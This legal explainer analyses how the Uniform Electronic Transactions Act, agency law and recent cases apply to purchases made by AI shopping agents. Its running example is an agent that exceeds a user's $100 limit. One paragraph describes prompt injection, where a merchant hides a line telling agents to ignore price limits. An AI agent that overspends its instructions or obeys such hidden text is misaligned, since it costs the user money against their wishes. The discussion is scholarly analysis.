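# The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and contracts made by AI agents

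## What the Act does and where it applies

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA, or the Act) is a model state law on contracts, signatures and other records in electronic form. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft legislation, approved it in 1999, and every state except New York has since enacted a version. Its drafters were thinking of online bookshops and of carmakers whose computers reorder parts. Lawyers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that choose and take steps towards a goal the user has set, such as buying a product.

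Lawyers at the firm Proskauer give the example of a user who tells an AI agent to buy running shoes for under $100. The agent orders a pair from the UK for £250. Suppose the user never saw the shoes, the price or the seller's terms. Is there a contract if no human on the buyer's side looked at the deal? If so, does it bind the user, despite the $100 limit, or perhaps the company that supplied the agent? And can the user undo the order as an error? The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats existing electronic transactions law as the starting point for mistaken purchases like this, with UETA as the main example. The Act largely answers the first question but is much less help with the other two, because its drafters meant to change as little contract law as they could.

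### From model act to state law

American contract law is mostly state law, so a company that sells across the country deals with about fifty versions of it. The Uniform Law Commission has worked since 1892 to make state laws more consistent. The Act's title page uses the Commission's former name, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The Commission now has more than 350 members, including practising lawyers, judges, law professors and legislators (Uniform Law Commission, 2026).

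The Uniform Law Commission can only propose laws, as the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau (2024) explains, and a uniform law has no force in a state until the legislature adopts it. Legislatures can change the text before adopting it, and they renumber its sections to fit their own codes. For instance, Section 6 of the Act is § 28–4905 in the code of the District of Columbia (2019).

A study committee first considers whether a proposed subject needs a uniform law. If the Uniform Law Commission decides to go ahead, a drafting committee typically works for at least two years in meetings open to the public, according to the Commission's *Drafting Committees*. A reporter, usually a law professor, writes the drafts but does not decide the policy. The full Commission then debates the text line by line at its annual meeting. Final approval requires the votes of at least twenty states, according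 to the Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026).

Henry Gabriel, a law professor who sat on UETA's drafting committee, recounts the Act's history in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000). The Commission approved the project in August 1996, after proposals from an American Bar Association committee. The first draft came out in April 1997, and the Commission approved the final text on 29 July 1999. The hardest issue was scope. Two of the drafts the committee considered, one from Illinois and one from a bankers' association in Oklahoma, covered every writing and signature under state law. Some participants feared that an act so broad would meet opposition in the legislatures and fail. Others thought that an act confined to contracts would be of limited use and would leave the status of some records unclear.

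The committee settled on a middle course, which it took from the United Nations. In 1996 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) had adopted a Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national legislation, which Gabriel calls the major impetus for UETA. Both texts rest on the basic principle that electronic records and signatures should have the same status as paper ones, and the drafters name Articles 5 to 7 of the Model Law as the source of UETA's section 7. UETA goes beyond the Model Law by covering dealings with state and local government, which the Uniform Law Commission added in 1997 because agencies wanted to move to electronic filing, and by including rules for electronic notarization and electronic promissory notes.

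### Equal treatment for the medium, other law for the rest

Section 7 is the Act's central provision. Under section 7(a), a court may not deny a record or signature legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form". Section 7(b) gives the same protection to a contract formed using an electronic record. Under the last two subsections, an electronic record satisfies a law that requires writing, and an electronic signature satisfies a law that requires a signature. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) contains the full text and the drafters' explanations.

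Section 7 says that a contract may not be denied effect "solely" because it is electronic, so an electronic contract can still fail for any reason that would defeat a paper one. The official comments, which the drafters printed with the Act and which courts consult though they are not law, illustrate this with two e-mail exchanges. In the first, A offers to buy "widgets" for delivery next Tuesday and B accepts. The e-mails count as writings, but neither states a quantity, which the law of sales requires, so the agreement is unenforceable. In the second, A offers to buy 100 widgets for $1,000 and B accepts, so that objection no longer applies. Section 7 applies in the same way to both exchanges, and the outcome depends on sales law, which the Act leaves unchanged.

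Two provisions make that division explicit. Under section 3(d), a transaction within the Act is "also subject to other applicable substantive law". Under section 5(e), the legal consequences of an electronic record or signature depend on the Act together with that other law. In the Prefatory Note, the introduction to the official text, the drafters state that the Act "is NOT a general contracting statute". They list the matters they left to existing law, including the two that matter most to a user with unwanted shoes. These are attribution, meaning when the law treats a record as the act of a particular person, and the law of mistake.

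So if the shoe seller sues for the £250, the user cannot argue in defence that the order was only data. Ordinary contract law determines whether the parties agreed on these shoes at this price.

The deference is not complete, though. Gabriel reports that the drafters found "very few places" where existing rules could not handle electronic dealings, but they did write special provisions for contracts formed by machines (section 14) and for certain errors in electronic records (section 10). These are the provisions that matter most for AI agents. The Prefatory Note also contains a sentence that reads much more like contract law than the rest, under which the actions of machines that people program and use "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. A seller's lawyer will quote that sentence, while the user's lawyer will quote the one about general contracting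 statutes. Much of the disagreement over AI agents arises because the Prefatory Note contains both.

### Which transactions the Act covers

The Act applies to electronic records and signatures "relating to a transaction", and section 2(16) defines a transaction as something that occurs between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs. A person may be an individual, a company, a government agency or another legal entity, but the definition does not list software. When two AI agents negotiate a price, their dealings count as a transaction under the Act only because each agent acts for a person.

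The Act covers consumer transactions. If Alice sells Bob her car for $2,000 through an internet auction site, the Act's comments treat the sale as a commercial transaction even though neither of them is in business. The drafters considered excluding consumer protection statutes but decided against it, partly because consumer demand was driving internet commerce. They also thought existing safeguards would survive. Laws that require a conspicuous warning, or separate initials beside a clause, still apply on a screen, and courts keep their powers against fraud and unconscionable terms. But the drafters were assuming a human reader. A conspicuous warning is meant to catch the buyer's eye, and it is far from clear what it achieves when an AI agent reads the page and the buyer doesn't.

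Section 3(b) excludes only a few areas of law from the Act. It excludes wills and the trusts they create, and the Uniform Law Commission later wrote a separate act for electronic wills. Another act, described in the Commission's *Current Acts*, deals with powers of attorney and other trusts, whose electronic signing had remained in what the Commission calls a "legal grey area". Section 3(b) also excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the set of uniform rules that the states have adopted for sales, bank payments, secured loans and other commercial dealings. The Code's articles on checks and funds transfers govern systems with many parties beyond buyer and seller, and the drafters did not want to disturb them. Other articles were already getting their own electronic rules, and amendments approved by the Uniform Law Commission (2022) have since updated the Code's terminology to account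 for digital records and electronic signatures.

UETA covers transactions under Articles 2 and 2A of the Code, which govern sales and leases of goods. The drafters wrote that excluding them "would largely gut the purpose of this Act". Alaska's bill at first left the sales chapter out of its scope section. According to a letter in the Alaska Legislature's files, the omission was a drafting oversight, and a later version put the chapter back.

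When an AI agent buys shoes, both UETA and sales law govern the purchase. If the agent pays by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs the transfer, and UETA does not apply to it.

### Agreement to deal electronically

The Act does not require anyone to use electronic means. Under section 5(b), it applies only between parties who have each agreed to conduct transactions electronically. A court judges this from the context, including what the parties did, and no formal contract is needed. In one example from the comments, a customer shows agreement by placing an order with an online bookseller. In another, someone who hands out a business card with an e-mail address has probably agreed to receive business messages there, though not messages about other things. The drafters doubted that a clause in the fine print of a paper form could count as agreement if the buyer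 had never dealt with the seller electronically. A party who has agreed to one electronic transaction may refuse the next, even if a contract says otherwise.

A user who sends an AI agent shopping on the web would seem to meet this test easily, and so would a merchant whose site takes orders. A merchant that sells online but forbids automated buyers in its terms is a harder case. Section 5(b) requires agreement to use electronic means in general and does not distinguish between a person clicking and a program doing so. The Act therefore probably still covers the sale despite the ban, leaving the ban's effect on the contract to other law.

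### Forty-nine states, New York and Congress

Adoption began quickly. California was the first state to enact the Act (American Corporate Counsel Association, 2001), and Gabriel counted twenty-three states by December 2000. The last few took two decades: Washington enacted its version in 2020, and Illinois became the forty-ninth state on 25 June 2021, when its governor signed a bill that also repealed the state's older electronic signature law, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021). The District of Columbia has also adopted the Act.

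New York has its own statute, the Electronic Signatures and Records Act. It gives electronic records the same force as other records but, as Proskauer points out, neither provides for nor prohibits electronic agents (UETA's term for programs that act without human review). A New York court considering a contract made by an AI agent would therefore have to rely on other law, most likely the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN), which has a clause on electronic agents. A New York appellate court has held that E-SIGN's rule of equal treatment is part of New York law, even for transactions with no link to interstate commerce.

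Federal statutes normally override conflicting state ones, but E-SIGN lets a state displace its central provision, section 101. Slides by the law firm Goodwin Procter in the Alaska Legislature's files describe two ways to do this. A state can adopt the official text of UETA, or it can pass another law that is consistent with E-SIGN and favors no particular technology. If that other law was passed after E-SIGN, it must also refer to E-SIGN by name.

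It is less clear what happens when a state adopts UETA with its own changes. The slides list four possible readings. Under the strictest, "Official Text or nothing", a state that made any amendment would lose its exemption. The dispute matters little for the basic question of whether an electronic contract is valid, since both statutes start from the same rule.

### No revision under way

The Uniform Law Commission does not appear to be revising the Act. In February 2026 it announced two new drafting committees and five new study committees, none of them on electronic contracting. In the spring, the only AI project listed in the Commission's *Study Committees* was one from 2023 on state governments' use of AI, which covers matters such as procurement, audits and bias. At the annual meeting in July the commissioners approved four acts and debated three more, and the list in Stradley Ronon's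 *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) includes nothing on electronic transactions.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, has already adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, and the decision adopting it mentions the growing use of AI systems to make contracts. In the United States, section 6 of UETA directs courts to read the Act in line with reasonable electronic practices and "the continued expansion of those practices", and the drafters expected courts to apply it to technologies they had not foreseen. Courts will have to do so for a while, because at the Uniform Law Commission's usual pace, even a drafting project begun in early 2027 would probably not reach the legislatures before 2029.

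## Electronic agents and contracts no human reviewed

A court that applies the Act to an AI agent will start from section 2's definitions of an "electronic agent" (the machine) and an "automated transaction" (the deal). Section 14 gives the rules for forming a contract in an automated transaction. The drafters wrote these provisions before software could choose a shop by itself, but they anticipated such software, and a comment briefly discusses how courts might respond to it.

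### The two definitions

Under section 2(6), an electronic agent is a computer program or some other automated means. The words "or other automated means" cover an AI model even if its billions of learned numbers are not a set of statements or instructions, which is how the Act defines a program. Someone must also have "used" the machine "independently" to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances, "without review or action by an individual", meaning a human being. The phrase "in whole or in part" suggests that a program can qualify for the steps it takes alone even if a person handles the rest.

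A transaction is automated under section 2(2) if it is conducted at least partly by electronic means and no individual reviews the acts or records of "one or both parties" in the ordinary course. A transaction can therefore qualify even if a person reviews one side of it. "In the ordinary course" concerns how a business normally handles its orders, so a clerk who glances at one order among thousands probably doesn't take that transaction outside the definition.

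In the official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives two examples of automated transactions. In the first, a customer orders books through a bookseller's website. The customer is human, but the transaction is automated because the bookseller's machine takes and confirms the order. In the second, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer when incoming data falls within pre-programmed parameters, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment, so both sides are automated. If an employee of the supplier reviews and accepts the order instead, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the whole transaction still falls within the definition.

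Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy running shoes and then goes to bed. The agent picks a shop, fills in the checkout page and pays. Because no individual on the buyer's side reviews the order, the agent on its face meets the definition of "electronic agent" in section 2(6). If the shop's server confirms the order, both sides are automated.

Suppose instead that the agent asks the user to approve the purchase before paying. An individual has now reviewed at least part of the buyer's order, though the user may have approved a picture and a price without seeing the shop's terms. The sale is still an automated transaction because the shop's server confirmed it without a human, as the bookseller's did. A company that adds an approval step to its AI agent therefore changes which rule in section 14 applies, but the agent's purchases still fall under that section.

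### Automatic or autonomous

It is harder to say whether software that makes real choices is the kind of machine the drafters had in mind. Comment 5 to section 2 calls an electronic agent "a tool" of the person who uses it. It says that person is generally responsible for the results because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". It also says the Act assumes a machine that can perform only within its "preset programming".

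The drafters thought it conceivable that, within the Act's useful life, electronic agents would be able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, "Can Computers Make Contracts?", on computers that might learn from experience, modify their own programs and devise new instructions. If that happened, they wrote, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly" to recognize the new capabilities.

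A party that wants to keep AI agents out of the definition can rely on the first half of the comment. The rule that a tool's user is responsible for its results depends on the tool having no will of its own and on someone having set its behavior in advance. Nobody programmed the AI agent to buy this pair of shoes from this shop in the UK. It worked out the steps itself, much as Allen and Widdison imagined. The party can argue that courts should not stretch the definition to apply the rule when the reason for it is missing. The word "may" also leaves courts free to decline to extend the definition.

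The argument for including AI agents is stronger. The enacted definition requires only that a machine act without human review, and it doesn't limit how sophisticated the machine can be. Only the comment mentions preset programming. The comment is not law, and it also invites courts to accommodate autonomous software. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) accordingly relies mainly on UETA for contracts that AI agents make.

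Excluding AI agents from the definition of "electronic agent" would also leave their purchases outside both of section 14's rules on formation, because an AI agent is not an individual either. A user could then again raise the old objection that no human intended the deal. Oddly, contracts made by the carmaker's simple reordering program would be harder to challenge than those made by a far more capable AI agent.

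Recent scholarship on the common law of agency supports the view of AI agents as tools. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, describes agentic AI as an "instrumentality" that its developer creates and its user deploys. A legal agent is a person with power to act for another, and in DeMott's view agentic AI is not the legal agent of either the developer or the user. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses this position and concludes that a tool's capacity to operate independently is legally irrelevant. Their position concerns agency law, so it doesn't decide what section 2(6) means, but it weakens the claim that autonomy alone makes a program something other than a tool.

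### What section 14 does

Under section 14(1), electronic agents on both sides may form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Under section 14(2), an electronic agent and an individual may form a contract, whether the individual acts personally or for someone else, such as an employer. Under section 14(3), the substantive law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

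| Buyer's side | Seller's side | Rule on formation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer clicks "buy" | Website confirms the order | Section 14(2) |
| AI agent buys alone | Website confirms the order | Section 14(1) |
| AI agent asks its user to approve | Website confirms the order | Probably section 14(2) |
| AI agent buys alone by e-mail | Shop owner answers by hand | Section 14(2) |
| Customer writes an e-mail | Shop owner answers by hand | None: no automated transaction |

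Under Section 14(2), an individual can make a contract with a machine by, for example, doing something that he or she is free to refuse to do and knows, or has reason to know, will cause the machine to complete the transaction. The comments illustrate this with a website that offers proprietary information. A visitor who gets in without indicating agreement to anything has no legal relationship with the owner, but one who first sees a screen limiting the information to personal use, clicks "agree" and downloads it should be bound by that limit. Section 14(1) has no test of knowledge or freedom to refuse because it doesn't require an individual on either side.

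According to the comment on section 14, the intention to make a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The carmaker is not considering any particular order when its computer sends one, but it decided earlier that orders of this kind should go out, and the drafters considered that enough. The comment therefore rejects the argument that a contract fails because no human intended it at the moment it was formed.

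This explanation fits an AI agent less neatly. The carmaker sets the parameters and uses the machine, so the same company is responsible for both programming and use. With a consumer's AI agent, the provider does the programming, and the user's part may be one sentence typed a week before. The instruction "buy me running shoes" also specifies far less than the carmaker's parameters do. It shows an intention to buy something, and probably an intention to be bound by a sensible purchase. Whether it covers a £250 pair despite a $100 limit is a question of attribution and authority, which section 14 doesn't address.

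Under section 14, contracts "may be formed" in these ways, which removes an objection but does not prove that any contract exists. If two machines exchange messages that never settle a quantity, the deal fails under sales law just as it would between two people. The Prefatory Note goes further, with its line that machines "will bind the user", but legislatures enacted the section, so a court that must choose between them should follow the section.

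Signatures raise a smaller difficulty. According to the comments, a human who clicks "I agree" has signed electronically because they adopted the process intending to be bound. Section 2(8) requires "a person" with "the intent to sign", and software is not a person under the Act. An AI agent's click is therefore a signature only if someone behind the agent adopted it as one. The comment that locates intention in programming and use covers contract formation but doesn't mention signing. This hardly matters for the shoes, but sales law generally requires a signed writing for goods priced at $500 or more, although payment or acceptance of the goods usually makes up for the lack of one.

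Courts have so far decided cases about AI agents under laws other than section 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on an AI shopping agent under anti-hacking statutes.

### Merchants that refuse AI agents

That ruling arose from a merchant's attempt to keep an AI agent away. Such attempts also raise a problem under UETA, which applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. The conference slides *Delegating to Machines* ask whether the merchant in such a sale "consent[ed] to transact with AI agents". If a shop's terms forbid them, one could argue that the shop agreed to electronic dealings only with humans, so section 14 does not apply.

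Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, is less of a test of this argument than it first appears. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorized access to protected computers, and a similar California statute.

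On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she found Amazon likely to succeed because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, regardless of whether users had. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The order never took effect because stays suspended it during the appeal.

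The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026 and sent the case back. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either statute, because the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The technical design also mattered, because the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, so those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

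Both rulings concern access to computers. Neither decides whether an order the Assistant places forms a contract of sale, or whether Amazon has agreed to deal with the Assistant. The appeals court expressly left open claims in contract and tort, including breach of the terms of service. It assessed only Amazon's likely success on an early record, and it noted that the result might differ for an AI agent with more autonomy or more direct contact with a site's servers.

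Lawyers will probably still quote the opinion in contract disputes. Its description of the Assistant as a tool matches comment 5. Its remark that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), could help the other side. A user might argue from this that nobody "used" the Assistant "independently", as section 2(6) requires. That argument seems weak because comment 5 describes a machine that acts without its user's further attention "once it has been activated", so an opening instruction doesn't disqualify it. Instructions from Perplexity's software don't count as review by an individual either.

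A ban on AI agents probably doesn't keep a sale outside the Act, since section 5(b) requires only an agreement to use electronic means and, according to the Prefatory Note, courts should read "agreement" broadly. But the ban is still a term, and its effect depends on contract law. On many sites the customer's order is the offer, and the shop accepts it by confirming or shipping. A shop that knows it is dealing with an AI agent and ships the shoes anyway will find it hard to deny the sale. If the agent posed as a human, the shop has a better argument for refusing to perform. A user who wants to get out of the £250 order might cite the ban, but the shop wrote that term to protect itself and can presumably waive it.

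A merchant's conduct may make it even less clear whether it has agreed to deal with AI agents. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of users who send AI agents in breach of its rules, but Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that there is no indication in the court record that it has closed any over the Assistant. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to prohibit automated agents explicitly in their terms and to keep records of enforcement. Other merchants are choosing to sell to AI agents, and Wu describes a standard for doing so, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. A merchant that adopts it has plainly agreed to deal with AI agents.

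### Terms that only software reads

Even a merchant willing to deal with AI agents has a problem enforcing its online terms. American courts generally enforce such terms if the site gave the customer reasonable notice of them and the customer did something to show assent, such as ticking a box. An AI agent can tick the box, but its user may never have seen the page.

Section 14(1) concerns whether a contract exists, and it upholds contracts even if no individual was aware of "the resulting terms and agreements". Section 14(3) leaves the contract's terms to other law, so a court could hold that the user bought the shoes and still strike the arbitration clause.

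Merchants have a reasonable argument for keeping the clause. Customers have never had to read online terms to be bound by them. In the comments' example of the restricted website, the visitor only needed to have "the ability to see the conditions". A user who has software complete the purchase has voluntarily given up the chance to read the terms, and it would be strange if people got better terms by shopping through an AI agent than by shopping themselves.

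Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, gives more weight to the user's side. Courts usually reject complaints about one-sided online terms partly because the customer could have read them and went ahead anyway. That reasoning is weaker if the customer never saw the page. Patel gives the example of a household shopping agent that buys an equivalent replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. Terms may also change after the user gives the instruction but before the agent acts on it. Patel still expects judges to be reluctant to throw out standard terms wholesale, and that seems right. The price and the goods will usually stand, and disputes will mostly concern surprising clauses.

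The tool theory helps a merchant show that a contract exists, but it makes notice of the terms harder to show. Under agency law, a legal agent's knowledge generally counts as the principal's, and that rule doesn't apply directly if an AI agent is only a tool. Section 15 of the Act offers a partial substitute. An electronic record counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such records and can retrieve it from, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". That could cover terms sent to an AI agent's mailbox, but it is less clear whether it covers a web page the agent reads and discards. The comments also leave the effect of a received record to other law.

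In *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026), Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that online commerce became reliable because it developed legal structures that built consent around human involvement. Contracts between AI agents can lack that involvement, and courts will have to decide disputes with doctrines that weren't designed for such agents. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, McCormack and Hoffman expect the results to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable, and urge companies to build the missing infrastructure before courts define it for them through litigation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), a summary of an interview with the two, lists click-through agreements and disclosures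 among the legal tools that may become harder to apply, and notes the difficulty of proving what an AI agent agreed to.

Patel is less worried about the law and expects courts to fit existing doctrine to new facts. Hoffman doesn't rule that out, and noted in the interview that courts have historically adapted doctrine to new technology case by case. They disagree mainly about how well this will work. McCormack and Hoffman's warning is persuasive on proof, since a merchant that can't show which terms were on the page will struggle under any doctrine. Their claim that contract law lacks the necessary concepts is less persuasive. The association also sells dispute resolution services, so it has a stake in how parties to these transactions handle disputes.

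McCormack's organization, the American Arbitration Association, is now promoting a technical remedy, the Legal Context Protocol, with the blockchain company Integra Ledger. McCormack explains in the association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that a merchant would publish its terms at a known location where AI agents could find and verify them. The system would then link the payment to a hash of the terms, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. That would settle arguments about which version applied, but it wouldn't show that the user had agreed to it, and the association acknowledges that the protocol doesn't solve problems of an agent's authority.

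Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) suggests, as a simpler precaution, that merchants try to show the user their terms before the AI agent completes the purchase. This restores the human reader whom the case law on online terms assumes, but the user loses some of the convenience that led them to delegate the shopping.

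## Who is bound when an AI agent exceeds its instructions

In Proskauer's example, a user asks an AI agent for running shoes under $100 and gets a pair for £250. Under section 14 of the Act, the user can't escape the order by pointing out that no human reviewed it. A better argument is that the agent exceeded its instructions. Section 9, on attribution, only partly addresses this argument. A court would have to decide the rest under contract and agency law, and lawyers disagree about which of those rules fit software.

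### Attribution and legal effect

Under section 9(a), an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the ...". In its comment on that section, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws says that a person's acts include those of the person's human agents and those of "an electronic agent, i.e., the tool, of the person". The drafters concede that the rule may seem obvious, but it prevents anyone from attributing an order to the machine itself.

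A merchant may prove attribution in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The drafters mention numerical codes, personal identification numbers and encryption keys as evidence that links a person to a record. The shoe merchant would have little trouble proving attribution, because the order came through the user's account and was charged to the user's card. But this evidence only shows whose AI agent placed the order, not what the user had allowed the agent to do.

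The comment gives three examples of orders that are attributable to a person:

- The person types their own name on an e-mailed purchase order.
- An employee types the person's name "pursuant to authority".
- The person's computer sends an order because inventory data have fallen within parameters that someone programmed into it.

In the examples, the employee has authority and the computer stays within its parameters, so none of them covers an agent that breaks a limit. The user could compare the £250 order to one placed by an employee without authority. Section 9 "does not alter existing rules of law regarding attribution", and those rules would not automatically attribute such an order to the employer. The merchant could reply that the comment's sentence on electronic agents makes no exception for agents that exceed their instructions. The merchant probably has the stronger argument, since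 the AI agent was the user's tool even when it overspent.

Section 9(b) treats the effect of a record as a separate question from whose act it was. The effect depends on "the context and surrounding circumstances" when the record was created, on any agreement between the parties, and otherwise on other law. A court can therefore hold that the order was the user's act and still consider whether the user must pay £250. According to the comments, if a signature is attributed to a person, so is the record, unless that person establishes "fraud, forgery, or other invalidating cause".

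The fraud exception could matter for AI agents because they can be tricked in a way that the drafters didn't foresee. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, note that current AI agents may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If the shoe merchant had hidden a line on its page telling AI agents to ignore price limits, the user would have a strong claim of fraud. If a stranger had planted the line, the user and the merchant would both be innocent, and section 9 has no rule for choosing between them.

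### "Bind the user" and "legally attributable"

The Prefatory Note states without condition that machines "will bind the user." But it leaves attribution to other law, so it can hardly mean that every order binds whoever switched the machine on.

The federal statute, E-SIGN, bars courts from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no counterpart to section 9's examples, and Proskauer reads this condition to mean that attribution depends on the terms of service governing the transaction or on general contract law.

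In New York, where a court would probably turn to E-SIGN, the merchant would need to show that the AI agent's action was legally attributable to the user before it could rely on E-SIGN's clause on electronic agents. In the other states, the merchant would start from section 14 of UETA and establish attribution under section 9. The difference could affect how the parties argue the case, but either court would need a rule from outside the statute to decide who is bound when an AI agent disobeys its user.

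### The user as the owner of a tool

The simplest rule is that whoever deploys a tool is responsible for what it does. Proskauer finds that UETA seems to hold users responsible by default, because they most immediately directed or initiated the tool's actions.

The law professor Ian Kerr explained the reasoning behind such a rule in *Spirits in a Material World* (1999), published the year the Act appeared. People who sign a contract without reading it are normally bound by it, because others reasonably rely on what signers do and can't see what they intend. Someone who sends out a machine that creates the same reliance should be bound in the same way. The rule also places the risk on the person best able to control it, which gives that person a reason to program and monitor the machine properly. Kerr admits that the argument from reliance is weaker if both sides use machines, since no human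 on the merchant's side was aware of the order. Still, the merchant has shipped the shoes, and the user chose to buy without an approval step.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the case. The chatbot wrongly said that a discount was available, and the airline refused to give it. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision has no force in the United States, and it concerned incorrect information given to a buyer, not a purchase made by software. But the comment to section 9 rules out the same excuse, because it doesn't allow an order to be attributed to the machine.

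The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) argues that the law should treat AI programs as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) cites their principle that people shouldn't owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. Under this approach, the user couldn't defend the shoe order by saying that nobody, human or machine, meant to overspend. However, Ayres and Balkin mostly discuss harms such as defamation and copyright infringement. A duty of care determines who pays for an injury, and it would take a further argument to show that the user agreed to a price.

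Kerr also states the main objection to the tool view. Section 9 makes no provision for software that acts in a way that is "unknown, unforeseen or unauthorized", so the user would be liable even if the program malfunctioned. Kerr imagines a program that makes an unintended offer, which a buyer accepts knowing that the program's owner would never have agreed to it. Contract law would normally help an owner who had made such an offer by mistake. But Kerr argues that if the law treats the program's offer as the owner's own, the owner has made no mistake and gets no relief. Kerr concludes that electronic agents would have "an unlimited power to bind those who use them".

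That conclusion gives too little weight to section 9(b), which lets a court attribute the offer to the owner and still refuse to enforce it under other law. Kerr's objection is stronger against a court that stops at attribution, as a court relying only on the Prefatory Note might.

### Actual and apparent authority

Kerr would solve the problem with the law of agency. A legal agent binds the principal only when it acts within its authority, so a court would look at what authority the user gave the AI agent, or appeared to give it.

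Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to include. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over others that charge $100 and $75. The employer mentioned no budget, so the assistant probably had implied authority to pay the higher price. That would change if the employer had set an express limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example in which the principal authorizes $100 and the agent spends $150. If the extra spending was beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50 difference.

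By this standard, the AI agent had no actual authority to spend £250 on shoes. But the merchant can rely on apparent authority, which arises if a person's words or conduct make someone appear to be their agent and others act on that appearance. The user gave the AI agent an account and a working card, and the merchant could not see the $100 limit. A court applying agency law would therefore probably hold the user to the order, as it would under the tool view.

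The two approaches give different results mainly when the merchant had reason to know about the limit. Suppose the AI agent wrote to the merchant's sales chatbot that its user would not pay more than $100, then accepted a price of £250. The user could reasonably argue that the agent no longer appeared to have authority for the purchase. Under a strict tool rule, the user would still have to pay unless some other legal doctrine excused payment.

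Under agency law, a principal can ratify an unauthorized act by approving it afterwards. The act then binds the principal as if it had been authorized from the start. If an AI agent pays more for shoes than its user authorized, and the user learns the price and wears them anyway, the user has probably ratified the order.

The agency view has a serious weakness because software isn't a legal person. In an agency relationship, both sides agree that one will act for the other, and the legal agent takes on duties of loyalty and care. Desai and Riedl object that software can't consent to anything and that the threat of liability doesn't deter it. They also warn that treating software as a person could shield the people behind it from liability.

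Kerr had anticipated part of this objection. Agency law covers both the internal relationship between principal and agent and the external one between the principal and third parties. Kerr would borrow only the external part, so the software would need no duties. It would not need the capacity to contract either, because the law already lets a minor make contracts for a principal that the minor could not make alone. The intention that counts is the principal's. But Kerr accepted that existing agency law applies only to persons, and that a legislature would have to deem electronic devices to be agents for this purpose. UETA contains no such provision, although a court could still use the idea of authority by analogy when considering the "surrounding circumstances" under section 9(b).

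Even with such a provision, any rule that releases the user would leave the merchant with the loss. A human agent who overspends can be made to cover the excess, as in Riedl and Desai's example, but an AI agent has no money. Releasing users too easily is also dangerous, as Kerr's own comparison with Roman law shows. A Roman slave could bind a third party to a contract with the slave's master, but the master was bound only if he had authorized the deal. A master could therefore send a slave out without specific authority and enforce only the good bargains. A user with a secret $100 limit would have a similar advantage if the limit alone were enough to cancel an order.

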